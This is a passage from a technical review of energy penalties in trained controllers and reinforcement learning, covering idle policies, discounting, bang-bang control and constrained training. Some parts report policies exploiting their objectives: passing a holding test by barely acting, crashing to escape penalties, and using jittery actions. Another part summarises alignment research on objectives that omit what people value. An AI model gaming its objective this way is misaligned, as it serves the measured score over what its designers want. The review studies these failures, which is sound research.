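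At the largest penalty weight, the penalty alone would cause a signal error of about 0.0006 in the ensemble method, as much as the highest error in the study. With Adam it would cause at most 0.000003, so nearly all of Adam's error came from the training itself. Because the study measures error only in the control signal, the ensemble method's lower error does not show that its controllers ended closer to the target.

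### Adding energy from the start

In one nonlinear example, Böttcher considered a system with two states, dx₁/dt = x₂³ and dx₂/dt = u, that has to move from (0, 1) to (0.3875, 0.25) in two units of time. He found that including the energy in the loss did not lead to satisfactory solutions, so he instead trained the network on the error in x₁ first and then on the errors in both states. The resulting controller matched the target to two decimal places and used less than 1 per cent more energy than the minimum.

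The weight on the energy may have contributed to the failure, but Böttcher does not state the weight he used. The energy measure here is 4∫u² dt, or 8E. Adding it to the squared error without scaling it down would give a μ of at least 4, which is enough by itself to cause a large miss.

Böttcher also tested model predictive control, which replans the control signal at every time step and applies only the first input of each plan. Its objective had an energy penalty equivalent to μ = 0.01, plus a penalty on changes between successive inputs. This controller ended at (0.38, 0.29), about 0.04 from the target, and used 12 per cent more energy than the minimum. Böttcher attributes its larger deviations to the repeated planning, which optimizes only over a limited period. A controller with an energy penalty can therefore be less accurate and use more energy than one trained without the penalty,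 if something else keeps it away from the frontier.

### Antibiotic dosing

In the antibiotic example, Böttcher simulated a *C. difficile* infection in a model of eleven groups of gut bacteria. A drug that acts only on *C. difficile* was available for ten days, starting on day 100. The loss was the average amount of *C. difficile* from day 100 to day 150, plus μ = 0.01 times the average squared dose during treatment. After 200 rounds of training, the controller suppressed the infection and reached a loss of 0.061. A constant dose of one unit per day failed to eliminate the infection, and its loss was more than ten times as high.

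Here the loss is linear in the amount of bacteria, not quadratic, so its slope does not vanish at zero. The benefit of each extra dose still shrinks as treatment proceeds, because the drug kills a fraction of the remaining bacteria, while the penalty for the dose stays the same. The best controller therefore stops treatment before all the bacteria are gone, although the amount left may be far too small to matter medically.

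The constant dose is a weak baseline for judging the penalty. Its squared dose adds only 0.01 to a loss of more than 0.6, so nearly all of its loss comes from surviving bacteria. The trained controller's loss of 0.061 is consistent with an average squared dose of up to 6.1, equivalent to a steady 2.5 units per day, so the controller may have done better simply by using more of the drug. A constant dose of two units would add only 0.04 to the loss, and comparing it with the trained controller would show more clearly whether the timing of the doses mattered.

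## Energy costs in reinforcement learning and policies that do nothing

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, by trial and error, often without a model of the system. At each step the policy observes the state, chooses an action and receives a reward. Training makes actions more likely if they led to a higher total reward. To discourage energy use, a penalty for it is subtracted from the reward at each step.

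Novati, Mahadevan and Koumoutsakos (2018), in *Deep-Reinforcement-Learning for Gliding and Perching Bodies*, used this approach to steer a simulated falling ellipse towards a landing point 100 units away. The policy controlled the torque on the ellipse, and its reward at each step was the reduction in distance to the target minus a penalty for either time or squared torque. The policy trained to save energy took 137 units of time and used 4.3 units of energy (without the factor of one half). The policy trained for speed arrived 13 per cent sooner, in 119 units of time, but used 48.7 units of energy, about eleven times as much.

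The glider had little incentive to stay passive, because covering the distance earned a reward of 100 and incurred a penalty of only 4.3. With a smaller reward or a larger penalty, the best policy may be to do nothing.

### When standing still earns the most

Suppose that in the running example a policy earns a reward of 1 if the state is at −1 at time 1, and loses μE for its control energy E. Reaching −1 takes an energy of at least 0.5, so a policy that gets there earns at most 1 − 0.5μ. Standing still earns 0, and a push that stops short of −1 earns less than 0 because it uses energy and brings no reward. The best policy therefore reaches −1 if μ is below 2, and is an idle policy, one that stands still, if μ is above 2.

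The table compares this with the best controller for the terminal loss, which covers a share 1/(1 + μ) of the distance.

| Penalty weight μ | Distance covered with the terminal loss | Distance covered with a reward for arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 1.9 | 34% | 100% |
| 2.1 | 32% | 0% |
| 10 | 9% | 0% |

With the reward for arrival, accuracy stays perfect up to the threshold and then drops abruptly. Raising μ from 0.1 to 1.9 saves no energy, because the best policy already uses the minimum.

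Most real tasks only require the state to end within some tolerance of the target. If that tolerance is 0.1, the lowest-energy successful policy stops at −0.9 and uses an energy of 0.405. The threshold for μ then rises to about 2.5, and for any μ below that, the best policy stops at the edge of the tolerance.

### Learning to stop trying

Training can also produce an idle policy when μ is well below the threshold. Early in training, the policy acts almost at random and seldom succeeds. Suppose each attempt uses an energy of 0.5 and one in ten reaches the target. The average reward per attempt is then 0.1 − 0.5μ, which is negative for any μ above 0.2. At μ = 1, a skilled policy would receive a reward of 0.5 per attempt, but the unskilled one averages −0.4, so it can improve its reward by making fewer attempts. Once it stops making attempts, it has no more successes to learn from.

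The idle policy is a local optimum in this case. Gradient training on the terminal loss avoids this problem in the running example because the gradient shows which way to change the push even when an attempt fails.

Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds*, describe the same trap for simulated pedestrians who have to walk to a goal. They estimate the energy that a person uses per second, per kilogram of body mass, as

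2.23 + 1.26v²

where v is the walking speed in metres per second. The first term is the energy used at rest. A slow walker pays it for longer, while a fast walker pays more for movement, so the energy per metre is lowest at 1.33 m/s, close to the speed at which people normally walk.

Minimizing this energy can teach the pedestrian to stand still, even though it might seem a good way to produce realistic walking. The energy penalty accumulates until the pedestrian reaches the goal or runs out of time, so arriving helps by ending the penalty. Early in training, a pedestrian that wanders in the wrong direction is penalized for its movement as well as for the full time. Slowing down is the easiest way to reduce the penalty, and further training can keep slowing the pedestrian until it stops.

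### How discounting favours standing still

Most reinforcement learning algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is often about 0.99. Discounting makes training more stable, but it can also change which policy is best. Movement uses energy immediately, while its benefit comes later and is therefore discounted more.

If we divide the running example into 100 steps and use γ = 0.99, the reward for arriving is worth 0.37 at the start. The policy can reduce its discounted energy from 0.5 to 0.29 by pushing harder towards the end, when energy is discounted more. Standing still then becomes the best policy once μ exceeds about 1.3, instead of 2. Dividing the same second into 500 steps lowers the threshold to about 0.4, although the physical task hasn't changed.

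Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that a discount factor of 0.99 can make standing still the global optimum for the simulated pedestrians. In a further study, *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues showed that the best speed depends on both the discount factor and the distance to the goal.

Suppose a pedestrian has to walk 10 metres within 20 seconds, making a decision every tenth of a second. Without discounting, walking at 1.33 m/s uses 33.5 joules per kilogram and standing still for the full 20 seconds uses 44.6, so walking is better. With γ = 0.99, the discounted totals are 23.5 for walking and 19.2 for standing still. Walking more slowly reduces the discounted energy to 21.6 at best, so no walking speed beats standing still. Better exploration would not help, because the idle policy has the highest discounted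 reward.

A short time limit can have the same effect even without discounting. In this example, standing still gives a higher return than walking if the limit is below 15 seconds. In general, walking gives the higher return only if the limit is more than twice the time needed to walk to the goal at the most efficient speed.

### Tests with simulated crowds

In the 2023 study, Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained groups of 20 to 50 pedestrians in five scenarios, such as crossing a circle or passing through a narrow opening. They ran each training setup eight times. To compare the results, they measured the energy used and added a large penalty for pedestrians who did not reach their goal.

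When the reward consisted of penalties for energy use and collisions and a single bonus for reaching the goal, the pedestrians learned to stand still. Their average score was between 450 and 463 in every scenario (lower is better). In the main setup, the pedestrians first learned to reach the goal and only then to save energy, and they scored between 58 and 111.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues interpret the idle pedestrians' scores as confirming the local optimum, but discounting could also explain them. A further experiment in the circle scenario separates the two causes better. Pedestrians who had already learned to reach their goals were trained further with negative energy as the only reward. They soon stopped moving with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, but with γ = 1 throughout training, they continued to reach their goals as efficiently as in the main setup. Lack of skill cannot explain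 why the first group stopped, so discounting is the more likely cause.

Walking may not have used the least energy when γ was 1. Standing still for the 20 seconds allowed would use about 45 joules per kilogram at the typical resting rate, while pedestrians trained in the main setup used about 50 to cross the circle. Pedestrians trained without discounting may have kept walking because slowing down slightly would have raised their energy use, even though stopping completely would have lowered it. A good starting policy can therefore help keep training from settling on standing still, as well as help with exploration.

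Removing discounting is not an easy solution, since the authors found that it made training much less stable. They instead added a reward for each metre of progress towards the goal. If this reward is 2√(2.23 × 1.26), or about 3.35, a pedestrian walking straight to the goal earns per second

−2.23 − 1.26v² + 3.35v = −(√2.23 − √1.26 v)²

This is zero at 1.33 m/s and negative at every other speed, including when standing still. The best policy is therefore to walk at the most efficient speed, whatever the discount factor. The progress reward also helps early in training, because it rewards pedestrians for moving in the right direction before they first reach the goal. With this reward, pedestrians trained on energy from the start scored between 74 and 106.

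### Power and accuracy in a walking robot

In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues measured how a power penalty affects a four-legged robot that has to walk at a commanded velocity. The penalty was the estimated power lost to friction and heat in its twelve motors. The team trained policies with different weights on this penalty and tested them in simulation for five seconds at a commanded speed of 1.5 m/s.

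| Weight on power | Average power | Velocity error | Error relative to the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 W | 0.079 m/s | 5% |
| 1 | 13.7 W | 0.092 m/s | 6% |
| 4 | 10.2 W | 0.145 m/s | 10% |
| 10 | 7.7 W | 0.198 m/s | 13% |
| 20 | 5.5 W | 0.275 m/s | 18% |

Aractingi and colleagues list the first two errors as 7.9 and 9.2 per cent, but these are the errors in metres per second multiplied by 100, not percentages of the commanded speed.

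A weight of 1 saved 23 per cent of the power and increased the error by only 0.013 m/s, much less than the variation of about 0.06 m/s reported for each policy. Increasing the weight from 10 to 20 saved another 2.2 watts but added 0.077 m/s to the error. As on the energy-error frontier of a linear system, the first savings add little error and later ones add more. The paper recommends weights of 3 or 4, which save more than 30 per cent of the power with tracking it describes as slightly less accurate. But the error at these weights is about 80 per cent higher than without a power penalty.

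Most of the saving must have come from a change in gait rather than from slower walking. Even if the whole error at a weight of 20 were lost forward speed, the robot would still move at more than 1.2 m/s and use at most 4.5 joules per metre, compared with about 12 without the power penalty. One sign of the change is that the body rose by about two centimetres as the weight increased from 0 to 10, and standing on straighter legs takes less power.

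Aractingi and colleagues report that training fails at weights above 10. The policy at a weight of 20 was inaccurate but still moved the robot, since a robot standing still would have had an error of 1.5 m/s. The velocity reward decreases smoothly as the error grows, so performance can decline gradually, whereas a reward for arrival is given in full or not at all.

The robot could still learn not to move, because its reward also included penalties for slipping feet, unusual joint positions and jerky movements, and standing still reduces several of these at once. To prevent this, the authors multiplied all the penalties by a factor that rose slowly from zero to one, so the robot learned to walk before the penalties took full effect. In three runs without this gradual increase, the policies kept the penalties low but followed the commanded velocity less well. The gradual increase helps when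 standing still is a local optimum. If standing still gives the highest reward at full penalty strength, the robot may still learn to do it with continued training.

### When an energy cost improves behaviour

A modest energy cost can also make a policy better at its task, or make its movements smoother without using more energy. In the crowd study, one version of the energy estimate included the energy used to speed up and brake. In the circle scenario, pedestrians trained with this version had an average acceleration of 0.34 m/s², compared with 0.68 m/s² for those trained without it. Both groups used about 50 joules per kilogram by the simpler formula, which leaves out speeding up and braking.

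Waiting can also be the right action. In another scenario, a moving obstacle blocked the way to the goal. Pedestrians that first learned to walk quickly tried to rush past in front of it, and their average score was 111 even after they switched to saving energy. Those trained on energy and progress from the start waited for the obstacle to pass or walked behind it, and their average score was 85.

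*NFQ2.0* (Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller, 2025) tested a much smaller action penalty on a real cart-pole, a cart on a rail that has to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. The policy received a penalty of 0.01 for each step it spent away from the target position. Late in training, Lange and colleagues added a penalty one thousandth as large for every nonzero action.

| Measure | Before the action cost | After the action cost |
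|---|---|---|
| Time to swing up and stabilize the pole | 2.5 s | 2.3 s |
| Average deviation from upright | 0.60° | 0.54° |
| Largest deviation from upright | 1.9° | 2.3° |

After the change, the policy chose smaller actions and balanced slightly better on average, although the largest deviation increased. The differences in swing-up time and largest deviation are small compared with the variation between the five test runs. The policy also trained for another 61 episodes between the two measurements, so the action cost may not have caused the improvement. The paper does not report the electrical energy used.

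The experiment does show that an energy penalty this small does not necessarily make a policy do nothing. With the discount factor of 0.999 used at this stage, the total penalty for acting at every future step would be at most 0.01, the same as for spending one step away from the target, while the penalty for leaving the pole hanging could reach 10.

The discount factor also affects the opposite failure, in which a policy ends an episode early to avoid further penalties. Hitting the end of the rail ended the episode with a penalty of 1. Lange and colleagues chose this value because, at their original discount factor of 0.98, the total discounted penalty for staying away from the target forever was only 0.5. At 0.999 that total rises to 10, so a policy that couldn't yet balance the pole would do better by crashing. They raised the discount factor only after the policy had learned to balance.

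### Why energy per success is more informative than mean energy

Suppose a policy for the running example stands still in half of its trials and reaches the target with the least energy in the other half. Its mean energy is 0.25, half that of a policy that reaches the target with the least energy in every trial. Dividing the mean energy by the success rate gives 0.5 for both policies, because they use the same energy per success.

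Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw something similar in their 2022 crowd study. When they raised the collision penalty to 20, most pedestrians in a crossing scenario stayed where they were, and this setting had the lowest energy use of any tested. In other runs, one group walked efficiently while the other stood still, so mean energy was very low but the success rate was only 50 per cent.

*Learning Functional Specialisation for Bimanual Robotic Control* (Li, Kuhlmann and colleagues, 2026) reports both control energy and task error for a pair of simulated arms. One hand had to follow a moving target while the other held its position against a push. The arms had two connected neural controllers, which were trained by gradients through the simulation rather than by reinforcement learning, but the problem of comparing energies is the same.

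The study compared four training methods, which combined two choices. The two controllers either had separate goals, one for following and one for holding, or shared both goals. Each hand either kept the same job throughout training or switched jobs between trials. The study tested every method with four energy weights from 0 to 0.001, four levels of motor noise and four communication delays of up to 200 milliseconds. Each combination was run five times, for a total of 1,280 training runs. The table gives averages over all these conditions. Energy in the table is the mean squared motor command, without the factor of one half.

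| Training method | Success rate | Mean energy | Energy per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate goals, fixed jobs | 81% | 0.550 | 0.679 |
| Shared goals, fixed jobs | 71% | 0.683 | 0.975 |
| Separate goals, switched jobs | 28% | 0.510 | 1.955 |
| Shared goals, switched jobs | 41% | 0.647 | 1.558 |

The method with separate goals and switched jobs appears best on mean energy, although its advantage over the first method is not statistically significant. But it succeeded in only 28 per cent of trials and used almost three times as much energy per success as the first method.

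The averages combine all four energy weights, so they can be used to compare the training methods but not to measure the effect of the penalty. The penalty changed how much the choice of method mattered. Without an energy penalty, separate goals raised the success rate by 33 percentage points when each hand kept the same job and motor noise was highest. This advantage was small at the stronger penalties.

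Energy per success can still favour an unreliable controller. One that succeeds half the time with a mean energy of 0.2 per attempt uses 0.4 per success, less than a controller that always succeeds with an energy of 0.5. Energy per success is also undefined for a policy that never succeeds. It should therefore be reported with the success rate.

Both measures also depend on a test that an idle controller cannot pass. *Communication in modular robotic motor control* (Li, Kuhlmann and colleagues, 2026) describes controllers trained to move two simulated arms, reaching for targets and holding a hand still. Controllers with a single network succeeded in only 38 to 53 per cent of trials at medium levels of motor noise, but did better again at the highest level. The noise grew with the strength of the motor commands, so a controller that barely activated the muscles produced little noise. Li and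 colleagues suggest that such a controller could keep the hand still enough to pass the holding test without resisting the disturbance. The improvement at the highest noise level proved fragile when they made the disturbance stronger.

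## What a terminal loss leaves undetermined

A terminal loss fixes where the system ends but not how it gets there. If we divide the running example into 100 time steps, an open-loop signal is 100 numbers, and reaching −1 fixes only their average. The table shows four signals that all have a terminal loss of zero.

| Control signal | State at t = 0.5 | Largest push | Control energy E |
|---|---|---|---|
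| −1 throughout | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −2t | −0.25 | 2 | 0.667 |
| −3 in the first half, then +1 | −1.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 0 until t = 0.9, then −10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

An engineer would usually prefer some of these signals to others. The third overshoots the target and comes back, which is a problem if there is a wall just behind the target. The fourth needs an actuator ten times as strong as the first does. Lange and colleagues note that when two policies perform well enough, engineers often prefer the smoother one because it saves energy and causes less wear.

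That preference is part of what the engineer wants, but the loss does not include it, so the initial weights, the architecture and the optimizer determine which signal the controller produces.

### Behaviour from other starting states

A closed-loop controller also has to respond to states that never occurred in training. Suppose the controller in the running example is

u = b + k(x + t)

With b = −1 and a start at x = 0, the state follows x = −t, so x + t is always zero and k has no effect. Every value of k gives a terminal loss of 0 and an energy of 0.5, so neither measure can be used to tell the values apart. But if the system starts at a distance d from 0, the controller misses the target by d × eᵏ. The miss is about 5 per cent of d with k = −3, equal to d with k = 0, and more than seven times d with k = 2.

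Training can still change k, because the controller makes errors before it learns to reach the target. If b and k both start at 0, the state lags behind the path x = −t, and a negative k helps it catch up. With small steps, gradient descent ends at b = −1 and k ≈ −0.24. This controller removes about 22 per cent of the error from a displaced start. If b starts at −1, the loss is already zero and k never changes.

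Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, analyse this effect in linear systems that move in discrete steps:

xₕ₊₁ = Axₕ + Buₕ, with uₕ = Kxₕ

Policy gradient here means gradient descent on the entries of the matrix K, starting from zero. The loss sums the squared distance from the zero state over all steps, so it is not a terminal loss, but it also leaves out energy. Training uses too few initial states to cover every direction of the state space.

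The control signal can push every component of the state, so the best controller brings each training state to zero in a single step. This determines how K acts on the training states and their combinations, but not on directions perpendicular to them. Infinitely many controllers therefore minimize the loss. They all use the same energy when started from a training state, because they apply the same first push and then none.

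The trained controller's behaviour in the other directions depends on which states the system visited during training. Razin and colleagues prove that the controller applies no control in directions perpendicular to all of those states. If A and B are both identity matrices, for example, the system never leaves the directions covered by its training states, so the controller learns nothing about any others.

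The result is better if each step moves the value of every component to the next one, because a single starting state then leads the system through every direction. Let D be the number of components and H the number of steps. Compared with a controller that applies no control in the untrained directions, the trained controller's error there is at most

4(D − 1)²/(H + D)²

With five components, this is 64 per cent for a horizon of five steps and under 3 per cent for 45 steps.

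For systems with a random A, the theoretical guarantee is much weaker. It covers only the first training step and requires a tiny learning rate. With five components and five steps, it guarantees an average improvement of only about one part in 65 billion. Experiments at that size provide better evidence, with controllers for random systems handling unseen starting states substantially better than the baseline.

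These results also limit the earlier explanation for low-energy solutions, which assumes that the final state depends linearly on what training adjusts. That assumption fails with feedback, because the final state then depends on powers of A + BK. Razin and colleagues show that training can end at a K with a larger sum of squares than fitting the training states requires. This helps in their setting, because the smallest K that fits those states applies no control in the untrained directions.

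An energy penalty can worsen a controller's behaviour from starting states not used in training. In the running example, if we train u = b + k(x + t) from a single start with any positive penalty weight μ, the best controller is a constant push with k = 0, which does not correct for a displaced start. Training on the terminal loss from several starting states would favour a negative k.

Razin and colleagues also trained neural controllers to hold a pendulum upright and to bring a quadcopter to a target position. The untrained networks produced almost no control, so both systems fell early in training, and the controllers were therefore trained on many states below the starting points. The trained controllers performed almost perfectly from unseen starting states lower than those used in training. Good performance from the training states did not guarantee this, because the researchers also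 deliberately trained controllers that worked from those states but failed from the unseen ones. For the quadcopter, performance varied with the distance from the training states.

A small initial control signal can therefore help a controller generalize if the system moves through useful states on its own. The system in the running example does not, because its state does not change when u is zero.

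*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) recommends testing AI systems on criteria left out of training, as well as on new examples. For a controller, this could mean measuring energy and peak push from starting states that training did not include.

### When free energy pushes actions to their limits

Leaving energy out of the loss is least risky when the controller has to reach a target at a fixed time. Once the controller reaches the target on time, a stronger net push would make it overshoot and raise the loss. But pushes that cancel each other out don't affect the loss, so nothing in the loss favours adding or removing them.

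This changes if the objective rewards speed. Suppose the push in the running example cannot exceed a size U and the controller should reach −1 as soon as possible. The best controller pushes at full strength, arrives at time 1/U and uses an energy of U/2. With an actuator ten times as strong, it arrives in a tenth of the time but uses ten times the energy. Discounting can create the same incentive, because a reward for arrival is worth more the earlier it comes.

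Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain this with Pontryagin's maximum principle. They consider actions a between −1 and 1 that affect the state's rate of change linearly. At each moment, the best action maximizes

σa − c(a)

The best action a, between −1 and 1, maximises σa − c(a), where σ measures how much a positive push would increase future reward and c(a) is the cost of the action. If actions have no cost, this expression is a straight line in a, so the best action is −1 or 1 unless σ is zero. Switching between these two extremes is called bang-bang control. With a fuel-type cost of |a|, the best action is −1, 0 or 1, except when |σ| is exactly 1. With an energy-type cost of a², the best action is σ/2, limited to the range from −1 to 1, so the controller can also use intermediate pushes.

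In fixed-time steering, σ is zero throughout if the controller reaches the target, because a small push in either direction does not reduce the loss to first order. The principle then allows any action. If the actuator is too weak to reach the target, σ is not zero. In the running example with pushes limited to a size of 0.8, the best controller pushes at −0.8 throughout, even though the loss does not reward speed.

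### Experiments with bang-bang control

Reinforcement learning usually trains policies that choose from a continuous range of actions. Seyde and colleagues compared such policies with bang-bang policies, which can choose only the two extremes of the range. They used four learning algorithms on simulated tasks such as walking, running and balancing a pole. The bang-bang policies generally performed about as well, with some exceptions, including one algorithm's results on the cart-pole tasks.

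The continuous policies also often produced extreme actions, especially in a finger-spinning task and in tasks with two- and four-legged robots, none of which had an action penalty. In the cart-pole swing-up task, which did have one, the continuous policy used strong pushes to raise the pole and then almost no force to balance it. The bang-bang policy could also balance the pole, but it kept incurring the penalty for full-strength actions.

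Bang-bang policies, which take only extreme actions, might have performed well only because those actions help a policy explore. To test this, Seyde and colleagues trained new policies to copy a continuous policy that had already learned the task. Bang-bang policies copied it well in every task except humanoid walking, so intermediate actions added little to performance in most of these tasks.

The researchers then penalized large actions and abrupt changes for the two- and four-legged robots. The policies' actions became smaller and smoother, but their gaits were only slightly more robust to disturbances such as sensor noise and delays. The four-legged robot also scored lower on the original reward. That reward did not count effort, so the lower score shows how much the penalties reduced task performance, not that the new gait was worse overall.

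Action costs caused a larger problem when rewards were rare. The continuous policies learned to avoid the costs by staying idle, so they earned no reward. The bang-bang policies could not reduce their costs by acting less, so they kept exploring and solved the tasks.

*Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning* (2025) reports that penalizing the size or variation of actions slowed learning and slightly reduced performance on a three-dimensional control task, even though the penalties were switched off early in training. The actions became smoother, but oscillations remained, and later experiments did not use the penalties.

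*Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning tends to exploit rapidly changing actions to earn more reward when nothing penalises them. The resulting jittery movements can make a policy fail when engineers transfer it from simulation to a real robot.

Low energy does not rule out jitter either. In the running example, adding a push that alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 at every time step increases the energy by only 1 per cent. An engineer who needs smooth control has to check for jitter separately.

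### The argument about omitted attributes

AI alignment researchers study a more general form of this problem. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world and an AI system whose objective includes only some of them. The person prefers more of each attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs between them.

They prove that if the system fully optimizes its objective and settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the system could reduce one slightly and use the freed resources to improve an attribute in the objective. They also show when this makes the person arbitrarily worse off. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

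In a control task, the omitted attribute can be energy savings. Under the argument, the controller will then use as much energy as possible if extra energy always improves the objective. The table shows where this assumption holds.

| Task | Does extra energy improve the objective? | Energy use if energy is free |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a target at a fixed time | Only until the controller can reach it | Depends on how training is set up |
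| Reach a target at a fixed time with too weak an actuator | Yes | As high as the actuator allows |
| Reach a target as soon as possible | Yes | As high as the actuator allows until arrival |
| Earn a discounted reward for arriving at any time | Yes | As high as the actuator allows until arrival |

The proof does not hold for the first task because the terminal loss cannot fall below zero. Once the controller reaches the target, using more energy cannot reduce the loss further. The loss neither drives energy use to an extreme nor keeps it low.

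Even when the assumption holds, the harm may be limited. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, notes that the result depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. In one of Neth's examples, a person values the sum of two features, and a system that optimizes only one raises the total from 4 to about 4.25, because the other reaches its lower limit before the losses outweigh the gains. Actuator limits can have a similar effect in control. If pushes cannot exceed 1, energy cannot exceed 0.5 per unit of time.

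Neth also shows that an incomplete objective and the person's true preferences can have the same optimum. This happens in the running example if the controller can only produce a constant push. The only push that reaches the target is also the one with the least energy, so leaving energy out of the objective doesn't change the optimum.

The argument also assumes that training optimizes the objective completely. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that trained models systematically deviate from their objectives because of limits in the model, the data and the optimization. In a speed task, imperfect training might stop before the controller pushes at full strength. In a steering task, it might stop before the controller reaches the target or before it settles on a low-energy signal.

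*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines objectives that score outcomes instead of actions, as a terminal loss does. Under the paper's assumptions, a highly capable AI system causes a catastrophe unless its objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. This does not fit a simple steering task, where a state close to the target is almost as good as the target. A second theorem allows similar outcomes to share a value, but still treats the values of different groups of outcomes as independent.

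They also prove that limited optimization can produce better results than none, and mention early stopping as one way to limit it. In fixed-time steering, however, early stopping can leave the controller short of its target.

Adding energy to the objective solves only part of the problem. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study AI systems that value every attribute people care about but trade them off differently than people do. They prove that if the range of possible outcomes is bounded, some such system will choose the point on the frontier that people like least. The proof doesn't show how likely training is to produce such a system.

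In control, the penalty weight μ sets the trade-off between energy and error, and a badly chosen value can produce a controller that does almost nothing.

### Can a designer rely on implicit energy regularization?

Relying on implicit energy regularization is easiest to justify when a known system has to reach a target at a fixed time and its actuator is strong enough to get it there. Using extra energy then does not lower the loss, and there is no energy penalty to favour missing the target. Small initial weights and suitable training settings can lead to a solution close to the minimum energy. If low energy is desirable but not essential, implicit regularization is a reasonable first approach, and the designer can measure the energy after training.

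Treating the effect as part of the specification is much riskier. If an engineer later changes the optimizer, adds layers or continues training from old weights, the energy could rise while the terminal loss stays at zero, so the usual measure of success would not reveal the problem. Adding a reward for early arrival would be riskier still, because it directly favours using more energy.

A designer can therefore use implicit energy regularization to look for a low-energy controller, but should not rely on it to enforce an energy limit. Enforcing a limit needs an explicit requirement, for example that the controller reaches the target within a terminal error of 0.01 from each of twenty test starts and uses at most 10 per cent more than the minimum energy. A controller that uses too much energy would then fail the test, whatever optimizer or initial weights produced it.

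## Objectives that keep accuracy from being traded for energy

An accuracy test after training can reject a controller that misses its target, but it does not help training find a better one. With a squared terminal loss and an energy penalty, the controller with the lowest total loss stops short of the target for every positive μ. Several changes to the objective or training procedure remove this error or limit it to a size the designer chooses.

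### A limit on the error

The most direct change is to make accuracy a constraint, minimizing E subject to a terminal error of at most ε. In the running example, the solution is the constant signal −(1 − ε), which uses energy (1 − ε)²/2. For ε = 0.01 the energy is 0.490, about 2 per cent less than the 0.5 needed for exact arrival, and this is the most the controller can save within the constraint.

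A squared error with a penalty weight of 1/99 gives the same controller, but the designer has to find that weight. To leave an error of 0.01, the weight μ must be about 0.010 in the running example. In the two-state system, it must be about 0.0007 for the task from (1, 0.5) to (0, 0) and 0.0003 for the task from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, −1). With a constraint, the designer sets ε to 0.01 in all three cases.

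To enforce the constraint, training puts a price p on the error and adjusts it along the way. Let r be the distance by which the state stops short of −1. Training starts with p = 0 and alternates between two steps:

1. Change the controller to lower E + p(r − ε).
2. Add s(r − ε) to p, where s is a step size, but never let p fall below zero.

The penalty weight p, a Lagrange multiplier, rises while the error is above the limit and falls while it is below. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned penalty for violating the constraint.

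In the running example, the best controller for a given multiplier p outputs the constant −p. The table shows the results for ε = 0.01 and s = 0.5 when we retrain the controller fully after each update to p.

| Price updates | Price p | Terminal error | Control energy E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.505 | 0.123 |
| 2 | 0.743 | 0.258 | 0.276 |
| 5 | 0.959 | 0.041 | 0.460 |
| 10 | 0.989 | 0.011 | 0.489 |

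The error settles at the limit because a controller with a lower error could use less energy by becoming less accurate. A designer who needs an error below 0.01 in use should therefore train with ε below 0.01.

The error limit may also be impossible to meet. If pushes cannot exceed 0.8, the error never falls below 0.2, and the multiplier that enforces the limit keeps rising by 0.095 per update. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, points out that a multiplier that never stops growing is a useful sign of an impossible requirement.

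### Why the price can oscillate

Retraining the controller fully after each update to the multiplier on the error limit would take too long for a large network, so training usually changes both together. This can make them oscillate. In the running example, suppose the push and the multiplier both start at 0 and change in small steps with the same learning rate. The multiplier keeps rising as long as the error is above the limit, so it is too high by the time the error reaches the limit. The push overshoots to about −1.15, swings back and eventually settles at −0.99.

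With small steps, the shortfall r follows the equation of a damped spring,

r″ + r′ + a(r − ε) = 0

where a is the price's learning rate divided by the controller's, and the primes stand for derivatives with respect to training time. The shortfall oscillates if a is above ¼.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, derive a similar equation for constrained problems in general. They identify the usual update of the Lagrange multiplier as integral control, which reacts to the sum of all past violations. Their method adds a term proportional to the current violation and another that depends on how fast it is changing. In the running example, a proportional term with coefficient b changes the damping from r′ to (1 + b)r′. With a = 1 and b = 1, the error falls to 0.01 without overshooting. In a simulated task with a four-legged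 robot, the extra terms damped the oscillations and greatly reduced the violations.

The extra terms add coefficients that must be set, which *CSPO* (2026) lists as the drawback of the smoother training. *LOCU* (2026) reports that when several constraints interact, only a narrow range of the tested coefficients kept the constrained quantities reasonably close to their limits.

We can also remove the error by shifting the target, without changing μ. With a squared error and μ = 0.1, the controller in the running example stops 9.1 per cent short. If we move the training target 0.091 beyond the real one and train again, the state stops 0.83 per cent short of the real target. If we add this new miss to the shift and retrain, the error falls to 0.075 per cent. Each round divides the error by 11, and the signal approaches the minimum-energy control. In a linear system, each round multiplies the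 error in a direction with Gramian eigenvalue λ by μ/(λ + μ), so the hard directions again need the most rounds.

Shifting the target is one form of the augmented Lagrangian method, which combines a Lagrange multiplier with a squared penalty on the error. *AL-CoLe* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the trained models converge whenever the multipliers do. Without the squared penalty, the multipliers can converge while the models do not, and a good solution may then require averaging over several models.

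### Constrained training of robots

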